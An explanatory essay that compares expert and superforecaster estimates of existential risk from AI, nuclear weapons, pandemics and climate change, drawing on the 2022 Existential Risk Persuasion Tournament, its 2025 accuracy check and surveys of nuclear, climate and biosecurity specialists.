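Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study existential risk when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field relied too heavily on what they called the techno-utopian approach. This approach combines longtermism, the hope that advanced technology will let humanity reach a vastly better future, and the view that a larger total of happy lives is better. They pointed out that most people do not share this outlook, yet a small and unrepresentative group was using it to decide which dangers mattered most. They wanted a wider range of people and methods, and more democratic control. Cremer also reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly because they feared funders would react badly.

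Their argument applies to AI's rank because that rank depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. The usual definition includes a world in which people live on under the control of AI systems, but not a nuclear war from which humanity recovers. A different group might have chosen a definition under which nuclear war or climate change would rank higher.

An unrepresentative group may still estimate a probability correctly, but outsiders have no way to tell whether it has. A defender can also argue that nobody needs longtermism to object to being killed by an AI system. That argument is stronger for extinction than for the broader category of existential risk, which depends on judgments about what makes a future good.

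The philosopher David Thorstad has focused on the estimates themselves. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves so quickly that they soon leave humanity far behind. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as research advances, and that rapid progress in one area tends to run into bottlenecks elsewhere. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he concludes that effective altruists have overstated the existential risks from climate change, engineered pandemics and AI.

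One reply is that AI could be dangerous without a sudden explosion in its abilities, for example if people gradually handed over power to AI systems. Thorstad's claim about diminishing returns is also easier to test than most claims in this debate, since AI systems now do some of the research and anyone can watch whether progress slows. His blog series is more about concern over existential risks in general than over AI in particular, so AI might stay at the top of the rankings even if he is right.

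### Pressure to give a lower number

Some pressures push estimates down. In the discussion of the 2021 surveys, one researcher admitted that he had unintentionally given lower probabilities than he believed when he thought a high one would put his listener off. He noticed only after a couple of conversations. He also recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% in a survey he thought was anonymous, because he expected respected colleagues to say 10%. Others worried about starting a panic or, like the forecaster in the 2020 thread, about sounding alarmist.

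If this were the main influence, anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. The MIRI employee's survey fits this pattern, with results higher than most published individual estimates. Other anonymous surveys, including the one with the 10% median, don't fit it. But that survey had respondents choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that a low answer was normal. Its organisers could have tested this by giving half the respondents a blank box instead.

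Selection can also lower the figure that people use for comparison. Kestin and Soares note that career choice could bias AI researchers' estimates downwards. A person who expects advanced AI to kill everyone has a good reason not to help build it, so the ordinary AI researchers who supply the 5% median may be unusually optimistic for much the same reason that safety researchers are unusually worried.

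## What happened when experts and outside forecasters rated the same risks?

The surveys of AI researchers covered only AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons and several other risks. Eighty were experts, many with ties to effective altruism, and 89 were superforecasters, few of whom had such ties. If AI ranks first because effective altruists worry about it, the superforecasters should rank the risks differently.

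### How the tournament worked

In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Ezra Karger, an economist who ran the tournament with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others. Karger said that he and his colleagues applied for a grant in 2021, soon after Ord's table came out. Nobody had yet asked a large group the same carefully worded questions about all these risks.

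The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from every field mixed together. In the third stage the organisers merged teams from the two groups, and in the last each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote about five million words explaining their reasons. Everyone rated the main existential risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions.

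The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on the shorter-range questions, and gave prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the people who made them, so for distant dates the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each person also predicts what the superforecasters and the experts will say and earns more for a close guess. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people who had to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate on short-range questions as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. However, the tournament's headline figures for extinction are participants' own beliefs, which earned them nothing directly.

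Because the funders worried about information hazards, meaning harm from spreading dangerous knowledge, the organisers kept engineered pathogens out of the main tournament. The organisers asked about them in a single survey afterwards, without debate or revision.

### Who took part

The organisers approached people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on the risks, and asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on. Williams, a member of the organisers' team, later said that they also recruited some experts through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post invited people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare three hours a week for three or four months, and it offered between $2,000 and $10,000. It carried endorsements from William MacAskill and from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said that his foundation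 had not paid for the tournament but that he expected to fund later work of this kind.

About 500 people applied. Independent analysts reviewed their publications and careers to decide who was an expert and in what. The final group had 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. AI experts were the largest group because the organisers recruited roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each subject.

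About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had been to an effective altruism meetup. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Meetup attendance is a crude measure of the movement's influence, since a person can attend one and dislike it, or read the movement's forum for years and never attend. The groups also overlapped, since more than half of the experts had never been to a meetup and about eight of the superforecasters had.

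Karger called the tournament's experts a "convenience sample", recruited somewhat ad hoc and perhaps younger than the people usually thought of as experts. Next time he would rather sample from a defined list of 2,000 people, much as Grace did with conference authors. Williams expected the biological risk experts to be more worried about catastrophe than, for example, people at a global health security conference. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes a warning from an appendix to the tournament's full report that those who signed up do not represent the experts in their fields.

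Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster with above-average concern about AI, doubted that the AI experts knew much about AI. *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander's review of the results on Astral Codex Ten, quotes him as saying he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. But McCluskey met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and the experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories.

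The superforecasters had selected themselves too. Three of them told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and that forecasting them would be no fun. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts had stayed away because they would rather spend the time reducing the danger. If both happened on any scale, the tournament lost sceptical superforecasters and worried experts, and its results understated the disagreement between the two groups.

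The same reader of the full report cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suggests this is because superforecasters already see themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, while spending a summer on one is unusual for a professor. The experts who joined and stayed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and such people might also find it easier to believe that AI could kill everyone. This would select for concern about AI specifically, since worrying about nuclear war doesn't require the same openness. The reader proposed giving participants a personality test, or recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison.

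Karger agreed that the dropouts were a serious problem for measuring whether people changed their minds. He was less worried about the final estimates, because those who stayed mostly kept their original views and those who left would probably have done the same. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI did fall, from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Argument may have caused this, but the news that summer, which Karger also mentions, and the departures could have contributed.

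### AI and nuclear weapons as causes of extinction

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. AI came first in both groups. Here are their estimates for AI and nuclear weapons beside the two older tables:

| Source | AI | Nuclear | AI divided by nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey | 5% | 1% | 5 |
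| Ord's table (existential catastrophe) | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Tournament experts | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 |

The experts' risk estimates are about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear weapons. Both groups rate the risk from AI a little over five times as high as the risk from nuclear weapons. This pattern would appear if the experts were more concerned about risk in general than the superforecasters were.

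The experts' ties to effective altruism may have raised their estimate for AI, but on these figures, those ties are not why AI ranked first. Nine in ten of the superforecasters had never been to an effective altruism meetup, and the superforecasters still thought extinction from AI was five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. This is the best evidence so far against the claim that AI ranks first only because of who was asked.

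Ord's ratio of a hundred between AI and nuclear risk is the exception. His nuclear estimate is close to the superforecasters', so nearly all of the difference between his ratio and theirs comes from his AI estimate, which is 26 times as high as theirs. Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on how much more dangerous nuclear weapons are than natural causes (10 times for Ord, 17 times for the superforecasters), but they disagree on how AI compares with nuclear weapons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, is therefore only partly right that they agree on the ratios between risks.

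The same 88 superforecasters rated both risks to give the ratio of 5.1, but the experts' ratio of 5.5 compares the 3% from 29 AI specialists with the 0.55% from 13 nuclear specialists. This is a flaw in the experts' ratio because any extra worry each group has about its own subject may partly cancel out.

The Forecasting Research Institute also reports other experts' median estimates of extinction from nuclear weapons. The median was 0.7% among 14 general existential-risk specialists, somewhat above the nuclear specialists' figure, and 0.19% among a further 44 experts. Those 44 were presumably recruited for AI, biology and climate, fields in which 32 of the 53 experts were AI specialists. If the AI specialists' own nuclear median was near 0.19%, they considered extinction from AI about 16 times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, a ratio three times that of the superforecasters.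 That figure is a guess, since experts in the three fields may have answered differently. A full comparison would also need the nuclear specialists' estimates for AI.

The group was also very small. With thirteen people, the median is the seventh-highest answer, so replacing a few volunteers could have changed it a lot.

The two sets of tournament estimates are not independent of each other or of the older tables. Participants debated for months, and some had read Ord. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. Those figures could have raised some answers, or made an answer above 10% seem extreme.

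The groups differ in more than just their contact with effective altruism. The experts had read more about existential risk, and the superforecasters had years of practice in starting from base rates and distrusting dramatic stories. Either difference could explain an eightfold gap in the level of their estimates. To separate these explanations, an organiser would need enough forecasters with strong records who belong to the movement, and enough specialists with no connection to it, to compare the groups.

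### Other dates, and a tenth of humanity

The steady ratio of about five applies to one outcome and one date. The tournament also asked about 2030 and 2050, and about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians for AI and nuclear weapons, again using specialists in each field for the experts, were:

| Outcome | Superforecasters: AI | Superforecasters: nuclear | AI divided by nuclear | Experts: AI | Experts: nuclear | AI divided by nuclear |
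|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 1 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 3 | 1.1% | 0.12% | 9.2 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.35% | 1% | 0.35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 0.4 | 5% | 3.4% | 1.5 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.53 | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |

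In five of the six rows, the experts' ratio is at least about three times the superforecasters'. Extinction by 2100, the row people usually quote, is the only one where the ratios match. The 2030 rows are weak evidence, because few people can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. But the rows for 2050 and for catastrophe by 2100 have larger probabilities, and in them the experts put far more relative weight on AI than the superforecasters do.

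Which risk ranks first for catastrophe by 2100 depends on who answers, with superforecasters putting nuclear weapons first and experts putting AI first. The mismatch between AI and nuclear specialists can't explain this difference. The nuclear specialists and the 45 experts from other fields both gave 8% for a nuclear catastrophe, and the specialists in general existential risk gave 7.24%. The AI specialists' 12% for an AI catastrophe is higher than all of these estimates.

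Experts and superforecasters both rated extinction by 2100 about five times as likely from AI as from nuclear weapons, and this match seems to come from their different beliefs about the aftermath of a nuclear war. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that the experts expected about one AI catastrophe in four to lead to extinction, not far from the superforecasters' one in six. For nuclear weapons, the experts' figure is one in 15, compared with the superforecasters' one in 54. The nuclear specialists thought a catastrophe was only twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but they thought it much more likely that a catastrophe would kill everyone. This raises their estimate of nuclear extinction enough to bring AI's lead among experts close to the superforecasters' figure.

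The organisers suggest that the two groups disagreed mainly about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, and less about the chance of a war. Nobody has been able to test the models of nuclear winter, and their results depend on assumptions about targets, seasons and the amount of soot. Some forecasters also noticed that much of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, though they could not tell whether the campaigning led to the frightening models or the other way round. The experts' estimate of 5.5 therefore depends partly on a field that has its own selection problem.

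The AI specialists expected advanced AI sooner than the superforecasters did, which explains some of the disagreement in the 2030 and 2050 rows. The specialists' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The specialists also gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. But timing doesn't explain the whole gap. In the survey after the tournament, the organisers told people to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%, six times the superforecasters' figure.

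These forecasts also date from just before the release of ChatGPT. Alexander notes that the Metaculus estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. If the superforecasters had raised their estimate by the same factor, from 2.13% to about 5%, and left their nuclear estimate unchanged, they would have ranked AI first at this threshold too. In May 2023, the institute called a few of them back, and they mostly kept their estimates.

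Participants' spending choices favoured AI more than their probability estimates did. The organisers asked them to divide each of three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophe. Experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share each time, except when superforecasters divided the $50 billion after the tournament and put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the margin, even if nuclear risk deserved more in total. A ranking of spending priorities can therefore put AI first even when respondents think another risk is more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people.

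### Pathogens and natural disasters

In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and natural pathogens 0.0018%. Those who answered the survey had a median of 0.225% for AI, slightly lower than the full group's, so they rated AI about 22 times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. Ord's ratio is only three. He also ranked engineered pandemics far above nuclear war, while the superforecasters rated nuclear weapons about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens.

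Ord and the superforecasters rank the same risk first but disagree about the second. If the superforecasters had copied effective altruists' ranking, they would have put engineered pandemics second. Their different ranking is some evidence that they thought for themselves, though they gave the pathogen answers quickly and without discussion.

The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 1% from natural pathogens, 0.8% from engineered ones and 2.13% from AI. At this threshold, they rated the risk from AI only slightly higher than the combined 1.8% for pandemics. Hadshar's comparison of the risks has no row for climate change, although nine climate experts took part. The 2008 survey form also left out climate change.

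The groups agreed almost exactly about natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes. The superforecasters gave these a 0.0043% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 0.004%. Karger had wondered whether experts would be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at judging small probabilities. This result persuaded him that they were not more worried about everything. Both groups seem to have used long records of past events where these exist.

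The experts' estimates for nuclear weapons and AI were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters', but the two groups' estimates for natural disasters were nearly the same. The superforecasters rated AI about 90 times as likely as natural disasters to cause extinction, and the experts rated it about 750 times as likely. AI comes first either way, but the choice of respondents changes its lead over natural disasters by a factor of eight.

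### Correlated answers and other people's forecasts

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks, and the organisers report that the correlation was strong. A sample that overrepresents people worried about AI should therefore inflate the nuclear figure too, which limits how much selection can widen AI's lead.

Karger offers two explanations for the correlation. Some people may see the world as more fragile than others do, whatever the threat. Alternatively, people may believe that one danger increases another: if AI helps somebody build a bioweapon or destabilises a nuclear standoff, a person who expects powerful AI soon should raise all three estimates. He doesn't think the tournament can distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the nuclear and biological estimates partly reflect concern about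 AI, and a table that lists each risk separately understates how much of the worry comes from AI.

People who did better on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they guessed others' answers, gave lower estimates for every risk. For the best fifth of guessers in each group, Hadshar reports median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five AI experts. That gap is less than threefold, compared with eightfold in the full sample.

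These results are weak evidence that the best judges from both sides agree on a low number. The superforecasters scored higher in this game only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so a high score may partly measure familiarity. Five experts are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

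Karger and colleagues found that the people most convinced of AI risk overestimated how high other participants' long-range estimates would be. This error would lower their scores even if they were right about the risk. The finding also fits the community explanation for specialists' worry, since someone whose colleagues are nearly all alarmed could easily misjudge how common alarm is elsewhere.

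The size of the estimates may depend heavily on how organisers ask for them. In a public survey that ran beside the tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI was 2%. The organisers then showed people the known probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again in terms of odds. The median dropped to one in 30 million. Some respondents were apparently just choosing the lowest number offered, because several again picked the smallest figure in a later version with a shorter list. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, thought experts and superforecasters would be much harder to sway. A critic replied that the effect was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. Nobody had tried this on the tournament's participants when Karger gave his interview, so it is unclear whether showing them known probabilities would change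 their estimates for AI and nuclear weapons by the same factor.

### The 2025 accuracy check

People who prefer the superforecasters' numbers because fewer superforecasters came from circles worried about these risks are assuming that less selection means better judgment. By mid-2025, enough questions had resolved for a first test of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions, on subjects from AI benchmarks to carbon capture, and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall.

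On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
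| QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. McCluskey recalled that in 2022 many superforecasters suspected the latest AI progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. That was a sensible inference from the history of AI, but it made their forecasts for the next three years badly wrong.

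The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too hopeful. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that pull carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better result on AI may partly reflect a general expectation that technology moves quickly.

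The test could also detect little skill. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Individual experts and outside forecasters did not beat either a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing the most accurate group would have.

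Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction and catastrophe. The most accurate quarter were not reliably more or less worried than the rest, partly because worried and unworried participants had made similar short-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when they will never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. But the same pattern would appear if both sides understood current AI equally well and disagreed only about where it leads.

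The superforecasters' 0.38% is therefore not an unbiased baseline for judging the experts' 3%. A group with fewer ties to the AI safety community may avoid that community's errors and still underestimate AI for reasons of its own. The accuracy check is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on how fast AI improves, but not on whether more capable AI would kill everyone. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

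## What have nuclear, climate and pandemic specialists been asked?

The 2022 tournament had about a dozen nuclear specialists and nine climate specialists, too few to show how either field ranks the risks. Much larger groups of specialists have given probabilities elsewhere, but for smaller disasters, over different periods, and nearly always only for their own subject.

### A survey of 110 nuclear specialists

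In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, a group that works on nuclear risk, ran the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*). They emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had enough experience to qualify, and 110 completed the first of two surveys. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

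The median answer was 5% among the specialists, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public. The middle half of the specialists' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

Open Philanthropy paid for the study, as it has for much of the work on AI risk, but recruitment relied little on effective altruist circles. Williams and colleagues looked for participants on the staff pages of nuclear policy organisations and in the author lists of relevant reports. They also asked prospective participants to name two people who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree, which helps keep one school of thought from filling the sample.

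The sample still had gaps. The survey was only in English, and very few respondents came from Russia, China or the Koreas. Most respondents worked in universities or think tanks. People with government affiliations tended to give lower estimates and people at advocacy organisations higher ones. The groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but if it is real, a sample with more officials would have had a lower median.

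Nuclear specialists gave five times the superforecasters' figure for nuclear risk. In the tournament, AI specialists gave eight times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI, and critics took such gaps as a sign that worried people go into AI safety. The nuclear gap suggests that some of the excess comes with specialising in any danger. A reader who discounts the AI specialists' numbers for this reason should also discount the nuclear specialists' numbers, and equal discounts would leave AI's lead unchanged.

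Williams and colleagues asked both groups about four contested issues, including whether nuclear deterrence is fragile or robust and whether a first strike would escalate. The groups didn't differ significantly on any of them, so these doctrinal disputes don't explain the gap.

Everyone was also asked to guess the specialists' median estimate. The third of specialists whose guesses were least accurate had a median estimate of 25%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the most accurate third. So the most worried nuclear specialists, like the tournament participants most worried about AI, seem to have misjudged how common their view was.

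### Earlier nuclear surveys

Nuclear specialists had estimated the probability of war before, though rarely and in small groups. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisit forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Forecasters in both rounds were asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, but only those in the 1997 round were asked about nuclear war, defined as the use of at least one nuclear weapon in combat.

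The 11 proliferation experts in that round were less worried about the near future than the 23 other forecasters. On average they gave a probability of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, against 13% and 18% for the others. At 50 and 100 years the two groups nearly agreed, at about 30% and 40%. In 2024 the specialists had been the more worried group, but with only 11 experts in this round, the reversal could be chance.

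The answer scale in 1997 went up in steps of ten percentage points, and respondents were told to write zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. An expert who thought the chance of nuclear war was 3% therefore had to answer 0%. Such a scale could not have captured most of the disagreement about extinction, which lies between 0.01% and a few percent.

For *The Lugar Survey On Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent 132 questionnaires to experts "whose opinions I value and respect" and received 85 back, a response rate of 64%. Non-response could bias these results less than those of the surveys of AI researchers, but Lugar's choice of whom to invite could bias them more. He had co-founded the main American programme for securing Soviet weapons, and no respondent thought their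 country spent too much on non-proliferation.

Lugar asked respondents how likely an attack involving a nuclear explosion was anywhere in the world, which would include a single crude bomb in one city. The median estimate was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten, and 79% of respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack.

A 2005 paper quoted by Johns Hopkins APL (2024), an American research laboratory, departed from that definition by reporting Lugar's ten-year average of 29.2% as the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States. Near the end of the five-year period, Arms Control Wonk (2009), a nuclear policy blog, noted that the world had avoided the worst cases. An event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten, so this is very weak evidence against the nuclear estimate.

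The think tank PS21 (2015) polled 50 national security experts on the probability of a nuclear conflict that would kill more people than the Second World War (roughly 80 million). It published an estimate of 6.8%, but gave the period as 20 years in one place and 25 in another. Williams and colleagues give the median as 5%, so the 6.8% is probably some kind of average. PS21's director said it was "very rare to try and put numbers on that".

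Here are the results for specialists in order of date, with the tournament's question about a tenth of humanity for comparison:

| Survey | Specialists | What counted as the event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues, 1997 round | 11 | One nuclear weapon used in combat | 10 years; 50 years | 5%; 29% (means) |
| Lugar | 79 | One nuclear explosion in an attack | 10 years | 20% |
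| PS21 | 50 | More than about 80 million deaths | 20 or 25 years | 5% |
| 2022 tournament | 12 | More than 10% of humanity killed | To 2050; to 2100 | 3.4%; 8% |
| Williams and colleagues | 110 | More than 10 million deaths | To 2045 | 5% |

The qualifying events in the table range from a single bomb to some 800 million deaths. Only the tournament's participants were also asked for the probability of extinction.

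### Ten million deaths and eight billion

Ten million people are about one in 800 of those now alive, and a tenth of humanity is 80 times that number. Several nuclear strikes on large cities could kill 10 million people and leave most countries untouched. For a nuclear war to kill everyone, most of the deaths would have to come after the strikes, from cold, famine and the breakdown of trade.

The median AI researcher in the large 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad from AI. The median nuclear specialist in 2024 gave a 5% chance of 10 million deaths from nuclear war. Ranking the two risks as equal on these figures would be misleading, because the nuclear event is so much smaller. The nuclear figure would be lower for extinction, perhaps much lower.

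How far it would fall depends on what fraction of nuclear wars that kill 10 million people would go on to kill everyone, which the specialists never estimated. If the fraction is one in ten, the 5% becomes 0.5%, close to the nuclear specialists' 0.55% in the tournament (though that estimate runs to 2100). If it is one in a thousand, the 5% becomes 0.005%. Whoever makes the conversion can choose the fraction without consulting nuclear specialists, and that choice can change AI's lead by a factor of a hundred.

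Taking the fraction from another survey doesn't work either. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a 1.83% chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 1.3% for the 21 years to 2045. Superforecasters in 2024 gave a 1% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045. Dividing 1.3% by 1% implies that 130% of the smaller catastrophes turn into the larger one, which is impossible. Different people answered the two surveys, two years apart, and differences of that size between samples are enough to make the calculation unusable.

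The 2024 answers imply an upper limit on the specialists' estimates of extinction risk, since a war that kills everyone also kills 10 million. If they are consistent, at least half of the specialists must put the probability of nuclear extinction by 2045 at 5% or less, and at least a quarter at 1% or less. Those limits are too high to settle whether nuclear war ranks above or below AI. Williams and colleagues say they did not explore larger catastrophes, and they mention nuclear winter as a reason a war could kill many more than 10 million.

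### What climate scientists put numbers on

Climate scientists often assign probabilities, mostly to the early steps from emissions to catastrophe. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives a range for how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet and calls it "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%. Other researchers estimate warming under current trends. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a range of 2.1–3.9°C by 2100.

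Some researchers also estimate physical damage. In one study that Kemp and colleagues cite, the annual chance that the four largest maize-growing regions lose more than a tenth of their production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Nobody has produced a comparable set of probabilities for how many people would die, whether states would collapse, or whether anyone would survive.

Scientists have formally elicited expert judgments about tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, changes abruptly or irreversibly. In the best-known exercise, Kriegler and others asked specialists for the probability of triggering particular tipping points at given levels of warming. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) notes that the answers differed significantly between experts, and uses an average of such probabilities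 to represent a typical tipping point in an economic model. If *P* is the experts' probability of a tipping point by 2100, the accumulated hazard *H* must satisfy *P* = 1 − exp(−*H*), and the model can then spread *H* over the years. The result is a cost per tonne of carbon, and deaths on the scale of a global catastrophe are not considered at any stage.

Some of these exercises, unlike surveys of AI risk, test how reliable each expert is. According to *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016), structured elicitation can use such tests to give more weight to experts whose stated confidence matches their record. This helps with overconfidence, but the tests use questions with known answers. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) points out that nobody can check a probability for a real tipping point until the transition has happened, so climate scientists test their warning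 methods mainly on model runs. Those runs have to include cases where nothing tipped, because a method tested only on runs that tip will look better than it is.

Estimates of risk can depend heavily on which experts are asked. In an early climate survey, economists' estimates of the damage from warming were about a thirtieth of natural scientists'. The economist William Nordhaus had asked 19 people: ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), a hostile critique, reports that eight of the economists worked outside environmental economics and that only three respondents were climate scientists, one of whom refused to answer the question. An IPCC report later listed the survey's overall estimate, a 3.6% fall in GDP for 3°C of warming, as expert elicitation.

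A factor of 30 is almost four times the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters on extinction from AI. There were so few natural scientists that the exact factor means little. But the estimate would have been very different if Nordhaus had invited ten climate scientists and three economists, and a reader who saw only the 3.6% could not have known how much it depended on who was invited.

For the worst outcomes, the IPCC gives ratings rather than the probabilities a risk table would need. Its reports assess five "reasons for concern", among them extreme weather and large irreversible changes, and the latest full assessment rated all five at "high" or "very high" risk for warming of 2–3°C. A "very high" rating doesn't indicate whether a billion people would die. The IPCC also summarises published research, and very little had been published on catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues cite a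 review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 9% had a dedicated discussion of the more extreme effects or of knock-on crises such as famine and war.

Kemp and colleagues proposed separate terms for the loss of 10% of humanity ("global decimation") and 25% ("global catastrophic risk"), and suggested expert elicitation as one way to study how climate damage could set off other crises. They also called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, noting that none of the 14 special reports published by 2022 had covered the subject. They gave no probability of their own for extinction or collapse.

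Luke Kemp also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk studies from inside the field. Several of his co-authors on *Climate Endgame*, including Timothy Lenton and Johan Rockström, are prominent Earth system scientists. So some climate scientists support the demand for catastrophe estimates, but it came partly from existential risk researchers.

### Pandemic forecasts for a single year

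Lugar's survey included an early question on biological terrorism. Respondents' median estimate was a 20% chance of a major attack with "numerous fatalities" within ten years, the same as for a nuclear attack. The survey did not define "numerous."

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI systems could match a top team of virologists on a test of specialist knowledge. It was 1.25% if AI gave many non-experts dangerous abilities, and 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

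According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the superforecasters' results were similar. Together with the 1997 nuclear answers, this means specialists gave distinctly higher numbers than generalists in only some surveys.

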